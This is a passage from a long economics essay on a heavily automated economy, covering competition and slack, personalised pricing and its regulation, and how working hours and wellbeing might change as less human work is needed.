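Mild altruism is more useful for enforcing rules. A completely selfish farmer would pay at most $1 a month to make one neighbour install a filter. With 5 percent altruism, she would pay about $36, even after allowing for the neighbour's expense. If a court will enforce contracts, the farmers may not need altruism. They can sign an agreement that takes effect only when all thousand have joined, so each chooses between $700 and nothing. Someone might hold out for a larger share, but the others would have plenty to bargain with.

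An agreement like this makes the lake's farmers richer as a group. Something that reduces output, such as leisure, is harder to protect. If the same farmers all agreed to work a four-day week, farms on another lake could take some of their customers.

### When relaxed competition wins

Slack does not always put a group at a disadvantage. In *Studies On Slack* (2020), Alexander imagines a planet of eyeless animals where an eye has three parts that must evolve in order. Each part increases an animal's food needs by 1 percent, and none works without the other two. An animal with a complete eye would easily outcompete its rivals. But if the least fit animals always die, those with only the first part will die before producing descendants with the second.

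If competition were looser, an animal with the first part might have only 1 percent fewer offspring. After a hundred generations, such animals would still be 37 percent (0.99¹⁰⁰) as common relative to the others as they were at the start. That leaves time for further mutations. Some competition is still necessary, because without it the complete eye would bring no advantage and would not spread.

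No animal can relax the competition by itself, but human groups can relax it by making rules. A researcher whose job is up for review every year does best to write fashionable papers. If her university gives her tenure, she can spend years on a harder problem. Universities that produce better work as a result may become more famous, and others may copy their rules. Alexander calls this a two-layer system, in which competition between groups shapes the rules for competition within them.

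Slack can even make markets more competitive. A challenger to a monopoly in passenger aircraft has to pay for a giant factory long before earning anything. If nobody can afford years of losses, the monopolist can go on overcharging. Alexander gives the Japanese car industry as another example. Tariffs protected Toyota and Nissan while they developed better methods, and both later competed successfully in America. But many protected industries elsewhere have stayed inefficient.

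Groups often fail to protect slack even when their survival depends on it. Alexander imagines animals that need 1 percent more food because they have shields against solar flares. Flares are so rare that unshielded animals take over between them, and the next flare kills almost the whole species. He also describes an experiment in which scientists killed off insect populations that grew too large, hoping the insects would evolve to have fewer young, but they evolved to eat each other's young instead. A group can protect its slack only if its rules bind its members and the benefits arrive before competition within the group eliminates the members who keep slack.

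Competition between groups also protects only slack that eventually helps a group compete. Tenure can survive if it leads to better research, and rest can survive if it makes people work better, but leisure that people merely enjoy gives their group no such advantage.

In the automated town, however, that afternoon off barely reduces output. If human work contributes 1 percent of output, halving everyone's hours reduces output by at most about half a percent. Rival towns would put little pressure on the residents to work more, but they would put pressure on them to consume less, because a rival that gave its people less land and energy could run more machines with what it saved.

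### What the argument depends on

Sacrificing other values can bring a competitive advantage in almost any economy. For example, a firm that keeps no spare stock can undercut one that does, at least until something goes wrong. This step in the argument does not depend on fast copying or weak property rights.

Competitors can displace those who refuse to give up slack only if coordination fails. A limit on working hours that binds every firm removes the advantage of longer hours, provided that outsiders cannot take the market. A firm that loses all its customers closes, but a displaced worker with secure property keeps her house, her shares and her free time even if no one will hire her. People are in danger only if they own too little to live on, or if somebody takes what they own.

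Technology removes some obstacles, such as workers' need for sleep and the slow growth of human populations, but it need not make coordination harder. Running a billion machine workers takes chips and electricity on a scale that is hard to hide, so governments may find it easier to limit the copying of machines than the size of families.

The prediction of very low wages is the most robust part of the argument. Wages would fall that far only if machines could do nearly all human work and be copied quickly, and if production depended enough on fixed resources. But this could happen even if courts protected all property and every firm obeyed the law. Humans as a whole would lose their surplus only if they also lost the income from land and machines. People who owned little could lose theirs much sooner if nobody shared that income with them.

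## Affordability margins and whether personalised prices could remove them

Someone with a secure income can still lose her affordability margins if shops learn the most she would pay for each thing and charge her that amount. Lower production costs do not prevent this, and better predictions of what she would pay make it easier.

### Five buyers and one good

Suppose five people each want one unit of a good that costs 1 to make. Their valuations, meaning the most each would pay, are 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2. A valuation depends on what a person can afford as well as what they want, so the person with a valuation of 2 may need the good most.

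If many sellers compete, they push the price down to 1. A monopolist who has to charge everyone the same price earns the most by charging 6, where she sells three units and earns 15. She would earn 14 at a price of 8 and 12 at a price of 4. A monopolist who knows every buyer's valuation and can prevent resale charges each buyer their full valuation, which economists call perfect price discrimination.

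| Valuation | Margin under competition | Margin at a single price of 6 | Margin under perfect discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 4 | 0 |
| 8 | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| 6 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | Doesn't buy | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | Doesn't buy | 0 |
| **All buyers (consumer surplus)** | **25** | **6** | **0** |
| **Seller's profit** | **0** | **15** | **25** |

The single price of 6 is inefficient because two people go without a good that they value at more than its cost. Perfect discrimination is efficient because everyone who values the good at more than its cost gets it, and any price cut for a buyer would reduce the seller's profit. By the Pareto test it is as good as competition, although it leaves the buyers no margin.

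Efficiency therefore gives no support to the claim that affordability margins will persist. Buyers need competition, privacy or law to protect them.

The 25 goes to the shop's owners. If the five buyers owned the shop in equal shares, each would get 5 back as a dividend. This would leave the buyer at 2 better off than under competition and the buyer at 10 worse off.

### Why it matters how a seller groups buyers

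Real sellers rarely know exact valuations, but they can sort buyers into groups, for example by postcode or past purchases, and charge each group a different price. Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2015), in *The Limits of Price Discrimination*, worked out every way in which a monopolist and her customers could end up dividing the gains from trade. Some grouping can produce any division that meets three conditions:

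- Buyers' total surplus is not negative.
- The seller earns at least as much as she would from the best single price.
- Together they get no more than the total gains from efficient trade.

The second condition holds because the seller can always ignore what she knows and charge everyone the same. With the five buyers, she earns at least 15 out of a possible 25, which leaves the buyers with anything from 0 to 10.

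Information can hurt buyers or help them, depending on who shares a group with whom. Suppose the market doubles, so that there are two buyers at each valuation:

| Groups | Prices | Seller's profit | Buyers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone together | 6 | 30 | 12 |
| The 10s and 8s; the 6s and 4s; the 2s | 8; 4; 2 | 42 | 8 |
| One 8 with both 4s; everyone else | 4; 6 | 34 | 14 |
| Each valuation separately | 10; 8; 6; 4; 2 | 50 | 0 |

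In the second row, the seller groups similar people and charges the keenest buyers more. In the third, one buyer with a valuation of 8 is grouped with two people who would pay at most 4. The seller earns 9 from this group by charging 4 and only 7 by charging 8, so she cuts the price to 4 for all three, and the first buyer pays half of what the product is worth to them. Everyone else still pays 6 or doesn't buy. The seller gains, and so do the buyers as a whole.

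A seller who chooses how to group her buyers has no reason to choose the groups that are best for them. *The Limits of Price Discrimination with a Bayesian Seller* (2026) explains that even with those groups, several prices are equally profitable for the seller, and buyers do well only if she picks the lowest. If she picked the highest, buyers would gain nothing. *A Note on 'The Limits of Price Discrimination'* (2026) revisits a technical step in the original argument, about sellers who set prices at random, but leaves the main result almost entirely intact.

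Even the best grouping could give the five buyers a total surplus of only 10, compared with 25 when sellers compete. Tekdir (2026), in *The Limits of Price Discrimination When the Market Is Unknown*, derives a limit that applies whatever the mix of valuations. If nobody values a good at more than 10 and it costs nothing to make, a monopolist's customers can keep a surplus of at most 10/*e*, or about 3.7 each on average. If competition pushed the price to zero, they would keep the good's full value. A good could therefore cost nothing to make in an automated town and still leave buyers with a fairly small part of its value.

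### How much value have sellers managed to keep?

In the past, sellers kept very little of the value of new products. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had captured about 2.2 percent of the total surplus from their innovations since the Second World War. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* explains that innovators kept about 7 percent at first, and that their profits then declined.

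Nordhaus used his finding that innovators keep very little of the surplus they create to question share prices in the dotcom boom. He calculated that the rise in the value of "new economy" firms between 1995 and 2000, roughly $6 trillion, would have made sense if their founders could keep 90 percent of that surplus. In *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (2005), he added estimates for major industries and again concluded that innovators keep only a minuscule fraction.

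This is the best historical evidence for affordability margins, but it comes from an economy where most shops charged everyone the same price. It also measures the value that innovators did not keep, and not all of that value necessarily went to buyers. If a new railway line makes commuting easier, for example, landlords near the stations may collect much of the benefit.

The consumer surplus from AI services already looks large. In a 2025 *Wall Street Journal* article, the economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated that generative AI gave Americans about $97 billion in consumer surplus in 2024. They asked users how much they would have to be paid to go without these tools for a month, then multiplied the average answer, $98, by twelve months and about 82 million users.

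People often ask for more money to give something up than they would pay to get it, so the estimate may be too high. Many of these users paid nothing, and a company that is still trying to attract customers may charge them later. The figure shows how much users now benefit and how much of that benefit sellers could try to capture.

### What happened when a company personalised its prices

The best field evidence comes from Dubé and Misra (2023), in *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*. They worked with ZipRecruiter, a website where employers pay to advertise jobs. New customers normally paid $99 a month. In the first experiment, the company offered new customers randomly chosen prices between $19 and $399. Dubé and Misra used machine learning to estimate how different kinds of customer responded, calculated a personalised price for each, and tested these prices on new customers in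 a second experiment.

If ZipRecruiter's original profit was 100, the best single price would raise it to 155, and personalised prices would raise it to about 186. Nearly two-thirds of the increase would come from the better single price, which requires no personal data. Customers had been getting a bargain largely because the company had not worked out how much it could charge. Many shops may be in the same position, and cheap AI could help them find out.

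Personalised pricing reduced total consumer surplus compared with the best single price, but more than 60 percent of customers gained from lower prices. The minority who valued the service most paid a good deal more. Dubé and Misra point out that consumer welfare could rise under a measure that gives extra weight to people who would otherwise get little. The customers were businesses, though, so the results may not carry over to households buying groceries.

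### Do shops already do this?

Evidence from ordinary shops is much weaker. *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* (Smalley, 2026) reports that many people believe grocers, airlines and ride-hailing companies use personal data to set prices, but that public evidence is limited. In one case it describes, a reporter changed his browser's location and found that people in San Francisco paid more than people in Phoenix for the same New York hotel rooms. A whistleblower also alleged that a ride-hailing app charged people more when their phone batteries were low.

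*New York City's surveillance pricing ban bill* (2026) describes two further investigations cited by the city council. One found that a large grocery delivery platform ran pricing experiments in which prices differed by up to 23 percent between individuals. The other found that the price of a television rose from $499.99 to $599.99 when the customer drove into the shop's car park.

None of these cases shows that a seller accurately estimated how much an individual was willing to pay. A platform that tests random prices will charge people different amounts without any information about them. The hotel prices depended on people's locations, which is a crude way of grouping them.

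Better evidence may come from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. In October 2026, the FTC ordered nine airlines, ride-hailing companies, delivery firms and retailers to explain how they use personal data in pricing. *FTC orders Walmart, Delta and others* (Durbin, 2026) reports that Delta, JetBlue, Instacart and Walmart deny using personal data to set individual prices.

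### Pricing rules in the United States

No federal law bans personalised pricing in general, and the FTC has said that it lacks the authority to ban it in all circumstances. In August 2026, it proposed a policy based on disclosure. *FTC Proposes Enforcement Policy Statement on Personalized Pricing* (Lent, Bershteyn and colleagues, 2026) explains that a business whose customers expect a common price should tell them that the price is personalised, on what basis, and what types of data were used. Calling the price "specially selected" would not be enough. The FTC had not published a final version by mid-November.

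States and cities have gone further:

| Place | Rule | Status in mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New York State | Businesses must disclose algorithmic prices based on personal data | In force since November 2025 |
| Maryland | Food shops and delivery services may not use personal data to charge someone more for food | In force since October 2026 |
| Connecticut | Retailers and delivery services may not personalise prices; other businesses must disclose it | Starts in July 2027 |
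| New Jersey | Sellers may not personalise grocery prices | Starts in August 2027 |
| New York City | Most businesses may not use algorithms and personal data to charge people different prices | Council passed it 44 to 5; awaiting the mayor's signature |

Seattle enacted a ban in October 2026. New York's state legislature passed one in June, but the governor had not signed it by mid-November.

Disclosure is a weak protection against a monopolist. Even if the five buyers knew exactly how the seller had set their prices, they would still have to pay or go without. Disclosure is more useful when buyers can go to another shop.

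A ban protects more of the margin, but not all of it. In the five-buyer market, it would force a perfectly informed monopolist back to the single price of 6, so buyers would keep 6 between them instead of nothing. Competition would leave them 25. A ban could also prevent groupings that help buyers.

New York City's bill is meant to preserve some of these by allowing discounts for groups such as veterans and pensioners. It also allows loyalty schemes to sort members by past purchases, as long as the business doesn't combine that history with other personal data. A shop could use this exception to raise its list prices and offer discounts to the customers it would otherwise expect to lose.

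### Pricing rules in the European Union

The European Union has no general ban either. Since 2022, online sellers have had to tell consumers when they use automated decision-making to personalise a price. Inside Privacy, a legal blog, notes that anti-discrimination law also forbids using characteristics such as race, sex or religion in pricing.

In November 2026, the European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, which would add a narrow prohibition. *The Digital Fairness Act* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) explains that a seller who knows with reasonable certainty that a consumer is a child or vulnerable could not use profiling to set a personalised price that is likely to cause harm. Sellers would not have to collect extra data to find this out. The European Parliament and national governments still have to consider the proposal.

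An ordinary adult would therefore get little new protection from a seller who had correctly estimated the most she would pay. In its *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC asks the EU for a broader rule that would prevent pricing based on tracking or profiling, with some exceptions.

### Could rivals, resale or AI agents protect buyers?

Competition is the strongest defence, because rivals who can make the same good for 1 will undercut each other even if they all know every buyer's valuation. The defence is weaker when the rival's product is worse. Suppose each buyer values the rival's version at 3 less than the original. The buyer at 10 values the rival's version at 7 and could buy it for 1, which would leave her a margin of 6, so the original seller can charge her no more than 4. The buyers at 8 and 6 also pay 4 and keep margins of 4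 and 2. The last two would gain nothing by buying from the rival, so they keep no margin. The total margin is 12, about halfway between monopoly and full competition. Sellers whose pricing software learned not to undercut each other could take more of the buyers' margin.

Resale stops a seller from charging people very different prices for the same thing. If one buyer pays 2 and another pays 10, the first can buy an extra unit and sell it to the second for 5. But resale only returns the monopolist to a single price, where the buyers keep 6 in total. Buyers also can't resell haircuts, medical treatment or software tied to a personal account, so resale may be possible less often in a rich economy where people spend more on services.

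Hidden valuations protect buyers for a different reason. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology lobby group, argues that an uncertain seller will often charge less than her best guess to avoid losing the sale. Suppose she thinks a buyer's valuation is equally likely to be anywhere from 6 to 10. Charging 8, her best guess, gives her an even chance of earning 7 after her cost of 1, or 3.5 on average, while charging 6 guarantees her 5. She therefore charges 6, which is on average 2 less than the buyer would have been willing to pay.

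The argument is correct, but the buyer's margin shrinks as prediction improves. If better data narrowed the range of the buyer's possible valuations to 7.5 to 8.5, the seller would charge 7.5 and the buyer would keep only 0.5 on average. Some uncertainty may always remain, though, because people's valuations change with their mood and circumstances.

Buyers could also use their own AI agents. An agent could compare hundreds of sellers, hide its user's browsing history, or wait for a better price. Many people now pay too much just because they don't have time to look around, so this would make competition work better. If agents could also bargain with a monopolist for an equal split of every gain, the five buyers would keep 12.5.

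An agent is much less useful against a monopolist who knows the most a buyer would pay and refuses to bargain. It could even leave the buyer worse off, because sellers could learn that limit from the agent. The buyer would need to be sure that the company running the agent had no reason to share this information.

### A bargain is not the same as money left over

A household can get excellent bargains and still have nothing left at the end of the month. Suppose a resident of the automated town has an income of $3,000 a month and spends $1,000 on goods and $1,500 on rent, leaving her $500. If machines then cut the cost of the same goods to $200 and her landlord raises the rent by $800, she still has $500 left.

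Her margin on the goods has grown by $800, but her margin on the flat has shrunk by the same amount. She gets better bargains in the shops but is no better off, because competition between shops cannot protect her from a shortage of land. Rents need not rise this much, and whether they rise at all depends on how people spend their savings, as with other goods in fixed supply.

A buyer can also have no margin on purchases she can easily afford. A rich collector might pay her full valuation for every painting she buys and still have millions in the bank.

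The two kinds of loss occur together when one seller controls a necessity. The most a person would pay to avoid starving is close to everything she has. If one company sold all the food in a town and could see every resident's bank balance, perfect price discrimination would take from each resident both her margin on the food and the money she had left over.

Employers could also use personal data to reduce the income people have to spend. The FTC is examining whether ride-hailing and delivery companies set workers' pay using information such as how often they have accepted jobs. A driver who would work for $12 an hour but earns $20 has a margin of $8 an hour. A company that knew her minimum and had no rival for her labour could cut her pay to $12 and take the whole margin.

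## Leisure and enjoyment when less work is needed

Automation may raise pay instead of cutting it, which would have two opposing effects on working hours. People would be richer, so they could afford to work less (the income effect), but they would give up more pay for each hour they took off (the substitution effect). The length of the working week depends on which effect is stronger.

### A model of hours and pay

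Boppart and Krusell (2016), in *Labor Supply in the Past, Present, and Future*, use a model of this choice to explain why working hours have fallen over the long run. In one standard version, a person who consumes *c* and works *h* hours gets this much satisfaction:

*u* = *c*^(1 − σ)/(1 − σ) − ψ*h*^(1 + 1/θ)/(1 + 1/θ)

The first term is the benefit of consumption, and the second is the burden of work. Three numbers describe her tastes:

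- σ measures how fast extra consumption loses its appeal. When she consumes 1 percent more, the satisfaction from one more unit falls by about σ percent.
- θ measures how strongly she responds to pay alone. If her pay rises by 1 percent but an extra dollar is worth as much to her as before, she works θ percent more.
- ψ measures how much she dislikes work in general.

An extra hour of work pays *w*, and each extra unit of consumption is worth *c*^(−σ) to her. The extra hour also adds ψ*h*^(1/θ) to the burden of work. She has chosen her best hours when the gain equals the burden:

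*wc*^(−σ) = ψ*h*^(1/θ)

If wages are her only income and she spends them all, then *c* = *wh*. Substituting this into the equation gives

*w*^(1 − σ) = ψ*h*^(σ + 1/θ), so *h* is proportional to *w*^((1 − σ)/(σ + 1/θ))

In the exponent's numerator, the 1 comes from the substitution effect and the −σ from the income effect. They cancel when σ is 1, which is the earlier case of a worker who keeps her hours constant. Hours fall only if σ is above 1.

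Suppose θ is 1 and she starts with a 47-hour week, about three times as long as Keynes's. If her hourly wage rises eightfold, the result depends heavily on σ:

| σ | Exponent | Weekly hours | Consumption, as a multiple of the old level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 47 | 8 |
| 1.5 | −0.2 | 31 | 5.3 |
| 2 | −0.33 | 23.5 | 4 |
| 3.4 | −0.55 | 15 | 2.6 |

Keynes's 15-hour week requires a σ of about 3.4, or about 2.1 if wages rise 25-fold so that people can also consume eight times as much. In the first case, as σ becomes very large, the model approaches complete satiation and the worker's week falls towards six hours.

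Boppart and Krusell's data point to a much smaller income effect. On average, productivity grows by roughly 2 percent a year while hours fall by roughly 0.4 percent, which implies an exponent of about −0.2. If θ is 1, σ is 1.5. Other pairs of values fit equally well, such as a θ of 0.5 and a σ of 1.75, so the data constrain the exponent more tightly than σ.

If working hours change with wages at an exponent of −0.2, wages would have to rise about 300-fold to cut a 47-hour week to 15 hours. With wages growing 2 percent a year, that would take nearly three centuries. Boppart and Krusell conclude that Keynes was right about the direction of change but "wildly off" about its size.

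### Hours per worker, per adult and per lifetime

The decline in working hours depends greatly on whose hours we count. Suppose a husband works sixty hours a week for pay and his wife works none. If each of them later has a thirty-hour job, hours per worker have halved, but hours per adult have not changed. If they also live ten years longer after retiring, the couple has more leisure over their lifetimes, but no more during their working years.

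All of this happened in the United States. Ramey and Francis (2009), in *A Century of Work and Leisure*, combined employment records, school statistics and time-use surveys to follow Americans from 1900 to 2005:

| Measure | Change from 1900 to 2005 |
|---|---|
| Weekly hours per worker | From 53 to less than 38 |
| Weekly hours per person of working age | Down by 5 to 6 |
| Weekly hours per person aged 25 to 54 | Almost none |
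| Weekly leisure per person aged 14 and over | Up by 4 to 5 |
| Total leisure over a lifetime | Up by almost 50 percent, nearly all from longer lives |

Among people aged 25 to 54, women's extra paid work made up for the fall in men's hours. Leisure in this group rose by five hours a week between 1900 and 1980, then fell back to its 1900 level. Teenagers and young adults did less paid work but spent most of the time this freed on school. People aged 65 and over gained the most leisure, 14 hours a week.

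Longer-run data support the optimists. Tabarrok's *AI, Unemployment and Work* (Marginal Revolution, 2026) estimates that work took up 30 percent of an American's life in 1870 and takes up about 10 percent now. Annual working hours fell from nearly 3,000 to about 1,800 without a matching rise in unemployment. But the share of life spent working also falls when childhoods, retirements and lives get longer, so it can fall even if a forty-year-old parent has no more free time than before.

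Economists also disagree about what to count as leisure. *Measuring Trends in Leisure* (Aguiar and Hurst, 2007) found that American men gained six to nine hours of leisure a week between 1965 and 2003, and women four to eight. An earlier version (2006) compared this to an extra five to ten weeks of holiday a year. In *How Much Has Leisure Really Increased*, Ramey (2007) objected that Aguiar and Hurst had classified activities inconsistently over time and counted some unpopular ones as leisure. Her corrected estimates are gains of one to four hours a week for men and three to five for women. Both sides find that leisure has grown and that the gains have differed by level of education.

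Employed Americans still work far more than the fifteen hours a week that Keynes forecast. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, they worked an average of 5.02 hours a day in 2025, counting weekends and holidays, or about 35 hours a week. The average for everyone aged 15 and over, including students and pensioners, was 3.0 hours a day, or 21 a week. This is much closer to fifteen, but Keynes was writing about people with jobs.

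The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026) reports that Americans average 5.2 hours of leisure and sport a day. This is now more than they spend on paid work, but it varies with age. People aged 35 to 44 average 3.9 hours, and people aged 75 and over average 7.4.

### Do people choose shorter hours, or do laws bring them about?

Most other countries have cut working hours more than the United States has since the Second World War. Across 25 countries, Boppart and Krusell find that hours worked per person fell by a little under half a percent a year from 1870 to 1998. They treat the United States after 1950 as an exception, where hours per person stayed flat because many more people took jobs while hours per worker kept falling.

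In *Global Labour Hours in Paid and Unpaid Work*, Andreescu, Loubes and colleagues (2025) find that annual hours per worker worldwide have fallen from about 3,200 to 2,100 since 1800, while output per hour has risen 24-fold. Their exponent is about −0.15, slightly weaker than Boppart and Krusell's. At that rate, Keynes's fifteen-hour week would require wages to rise about 2,000-fold.

Boppart and Krusell attribute the fall in working hours to stable individual tastes. Andreescu and colleagues think this explanation leaves out politics. Most of the fall happened between 1860 and 1980, when trade unions and workers' parties were gaining power, and countries with similar incomes cut hours at very different speeds.

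Present-day comparisons support the political explanation. Gethin and Saez (2026), in *How Much Does the World Work?*, use surveys from 160 countries and find that national income explains little of the variation in working hours. Teenagers and older people work less in rich countries, but income no longer predicts their hours once the study controls for schooling and pensions. People also tend to work shorter hours in high-tax countries, as Ohanian's explanation of Europe's shorter hours predicts, but the direct effect of taxes disappears once the study controls for labour regulation and formal employment.

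The two explanations can both be partly right, since a richer country can better afford pensions and its voters may want longer holidays. But if laws and unions caused much of the fall in working hours, higher productivity alone does not guarantee a shorter week. Fortune (2026) contrasts Iceland, where 86 percent of workers have shorter hours or the right to them after successful trials, with the United States, whose forty-hour standard dates from 1940.

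### Income that does not come from work

AI could shorten working hours much more than past growth did if people's income stops coming from wages. Like the rents of Keynes's gentlemen, a dividend or public payment makes people richer (an income effect) without raising the pay they give up by working less (a substitution effect).

In the model, unearned income of *a* changes consumption from *wh* to *wh* + *a*. With both σ and θ at 1, a worker who started at 47 hours now chooses her hours so that

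*h*(*h* + *a*/*w*) = 47²

If *a* equals her old earnings, she works 29 hours. If *a* is seven times her old earnings, enough to raise her income eightfold at her old hours, she works 6.6 hours. An eightfold pay rise would have left her at 47 hours. If AI also reduced her wage, *a*/*w* would be higher and she would work even less.

Real people who come into money cut their work much less than this. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind review of evidence on people who do not work or do not need to, reports that 85 to 89 percent of lottery winners in American and Swedish studies kept working. The average prize in the Swedish study was just under $400,000. At a 5 percent return, that would yield about $20,000 a year, and few people would retire on that. But in one American study, the winners who kept working had won an average of $5.2 million, which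 would yield $260,000 a year at the same return.

People can keep their jobs and still work less. Many of the Swedish lottery winners took a few weeks of unpaid leave at a time, and others reduced their hours. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) cites estimates that Swedish winners earn about 10 cents less for each extra dollar of unearned income, and American winners about 50 cents less.

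These estimates test whether individual tastes can explain the long decline in hours. In a model of this kind, if a 1 percent pay rise reduces hours by 0.2 percent, an extra dollar of unearned income must reduce earnings by at least 20 cents, because the substitution effect of higher pay pushes hours up. The American estimate is at least that large, but the Swedish one is smaller. One possible reason is that a lottery winner cannot by herself lengthen the national holidays or shorten her employer's standard week, as a whole country can.

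Forecasts about AI and leisure are sensitive to the same assumption. Esposito and Zhang's main simulations set σ at 0.6 and θ at 0.5. With those values in the formula above, multiplying the wage by eight would lengthen a 47-hour week to about 65 hours. A forecast that people will keep working long hours may therefore largely reflect the modeller's choice of σ.

If less work is needed, somebody still has to decide who does the rest. Suppose the automated town had a hundred people working forty hours a week and now needs only 2,400 hours from them. It can employ sixty people for forty hours or all hundred for twenty-four. Tabarrok compares these options as 40 percent unemployment and a three-day week. With θ at 1, the burden of work rises with the square of a person's hours, so the town's total burden is 40 percent lower when all hundred share the work than when sixty work full time.

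The calculation assumes that the workers are interchangeable and lose nothing by splitting a job, which would be false for many specialists. Still, Tabarrok is right that governments have more control over the distribution of work than over AI's total effect on it. He suggests declaring an "AI dividend" and creating more public holidays.

### Does AI lengthen or shorten the working day?

So far, AI has mostly been a tool that people use in their existing jobs. In *AI and the Extended Workday*, Jiang, Park and colleagues (2025) studied how this affects working hours. They used diaries from 2004 to 2023 in which about 124,000 Americans each recorded one day's activities. They measured an occupation's exposure to AI by comparing descriptions of its tasks with the text of AI patents.

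Jiang and colleagues found that after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, people in occupations more exposed to it worked longer. Those in an occupation three-quarters of the way up the exposure ranking worked 3.75 hours a week more than those in one a quarter of the way up. Over the full study period, the same difference in exposure to AI in general was associated with 2.25 more hours a week, or about half that after accounting for fixed differences between occupations. People made room for the extra work mainly by giving up leisure away from screens, such as socialising and travel.

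*Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (Suh and Oh, 2026) reports a 2025 survey of 5,512 Korean workers. Those who had used generative AI in the previous week reported that it cut their working time by an average of 3.8 percent. Across the whole workforce, including non-users, the saving was 1.4 percent, or about half an hour in a forty-hour week.

The Korean workers did not generally use this time to produce more. Suh and Oh asked them to rate their current output, counting their output before they used AI as 100. The correlation between time saved and change in output was almost zero, at 0.008. Suh and Oh conclude that workers took most of the gain as leisure on the job.

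Part of the conflict may come from what the two studies count as work. Suppose an office worker finishes a report an hour early and reads the news at her desk until she goes home. The Korean survey asked for actual working hours, excluding breaks and idle time, so she would report an hour saved. In an American diary, she might well record the whole afternoon as work.

The studies also used different comparisons. Suh and Oh asked people to judge how AI had affected their own tasks, and people may misjudge how long a task would have taken without it. Jiang and colleagues compared occupations, whose hours may have diverged after the pandemic for reasons unrelated to AI. The diaries they used extend only about a year past ChatGPT's release.

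Bargaining power may explain some of the remaining difference. Workers can keep the time they save only if their employer doesn't know about it or can't make them fill it with more work. Jiang and colleagues found that when the pandemic sent people home, hours rose more in remote-capable occupations with greater exposure to AI monitoring. The effect of AI on hours was also larger where a few employers dominated local hiring. The Korean workers' gain may also shrink if their employers learn how much time AI saves.

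Hours also rose more in industries where firms competed hard for customers. Jiang and colleagues suggest that these firms pass most of the gains on to buyers and have little left to share with their staff. Competition can therefore make goods more affordable for people while reducing their leisure.

Even the Korean result gives only limited support to the claim that people will have leisure, because the worker reading at her desk, like the baker waiting for customers, still can't go home.

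### Is free time enjoyable?

People can gain leisure without gaining enjoyment, as Keynes feared. In a 1985 survey that Ramey and Francis cite, Americans rated their enjoyment of activities from 0 to 10. Playing with children scored 8.8, watching television 7.8, work 7, housework 5.8 and laundry 4.8. If these ratings still hold, a machine that did an hour of laundry would improve a person's day more than one that did an hour of her job.

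How people use the time also matters. Television takes up half of Americans' leisure time. Between 2015 and 2025, the average time they spent socialising fell from 41 to 35 minutes a day, while time spent on games and leisure use of computers rose from 25 to 37 minutes.

These ratings measure mood, or how people feel from moment to moment. Chan and colleagues distinguish mood from life satisfaction, which is how a person judges her life as a whole, and from purpose, the sense that her life has meaning and direction. When someone stops working, one of the three can rise while another falls.

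On average, unemployed people's mood over the day is often about as good as that of people with jobs, because they spend more of the day on leisure. But their life satisfaction is much lower, and lost income explains only part of the difference. In a Danish study of plant closures, mortality was 79 percent higher in the year workers lost their jobs and still 11 percent higher twenty years later, despite Denmark's strong welfare system.

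Retirees do much better, with more than 90 percent saying they are satisfied in large American surveys. In one study that followed people through retirement, about 70 percent reported little change in wellbeing, 25 percent dipped and then recovered, and 5 percent improved steadily. Retirement also has drawbacks, including faster cognitive decline and, on average, a small loss of purpose, though people leaving physically demanding jobs with little autonomy often gain purpose.

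Choice explains much of this contrast. Between 20 and 30 percent of retirees feel they were forced out of work, and their wellbeing suffers in a similar way to that of unemployed people. Similarly, in one study of mothers, those who stayed at home but wanted a job fared worse than all the others, including those who had a job but would have preferred to be at home.

Income predicts life satisfaction better than it predicts a sense of purpose. Stevenson finds that each doubling of income goes with a similar gain in life satisfaction, with no clear point at which the gains stop. But people in poor countries are more likely than people in rich ones to say that their lives have an important purpose. Other researchers found that this difference disappears once they account for religion, so wealth itself may have little effect on purpose.

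Stevenson looks for other sources of purpose in the Japanese idea of *ikigai*, which means whatever makes life worth living and need not be a job. In a Japanese government survey, people's sense of *ikigai* depended only weakly on income and much more on volunteering and community life. That is encouraging for a society with less work, though people who already have a sense of purpose may be more likely to volunteer.

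Marinescu, in *Comments on Betsey Stevenson’s article*, is less confident. She thinks governments could more easily replace the income people get from jobs than the meaning. She also takes the rise in mortality after job loss as a sign that being without a job is itself bad for people. The experience of voluntary retirees is evidence against such a general conclusion. People who lose a job they wanted, in a society that expects them to have one, are in a different situation from people who don't need a job.

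### From people without jobs to a society without necessary work

All the people in these studies live in societies where most other adults work. That makes it risky to infer how everyone would fare if machines did nearly all the necessary work:

| Group | How they fare | Why the automated town could be different |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployed people | Mood often holds up, but life satisfaction and health suffer | They want jobs, and most people around them have one |
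| Voluntary retirees | Most remain satisfied | They can look back on a career |
| Lottery winners | Most keep working | Employers still need them |
| Gulf citizens in state jobs | They report high satisfaction | They have jobs, usually with good pay and light duties |
| Financially dependent spouses | Those living as they prefer do best | Many do necessary unpaid work at home |

Some of the harm of unemployment would probably fade if nobody had to work, because part of it comes from social expectations. A German study followed unemployed people as they reached retirement age and became "retired". Their life satisfaction rose significantly, though their income and daily routine hardly changed. A British study found that unemployment hurts people less when their partner, or many others in their region, are also out of work.

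This relief could take a long time to arrive. If AI replaces some occupations decades before others, the people who lose their jobs will live among neighbours who still respect work. Social acceptance of unemployment may not protect their health, since Chan and colleagues note that job loss raises mortality more where local unemployment is high.

The good results may not carry over to a whole society either. A retiree can feel that she has earned her rest, while a twenty-year-old in the automated town may never have had a job to retire from. A lottery winner who stays at work gets colleagues, a routine and the knowledge that somebody needs her, but if machines did her job better, her employer might keep her on only as a favour.

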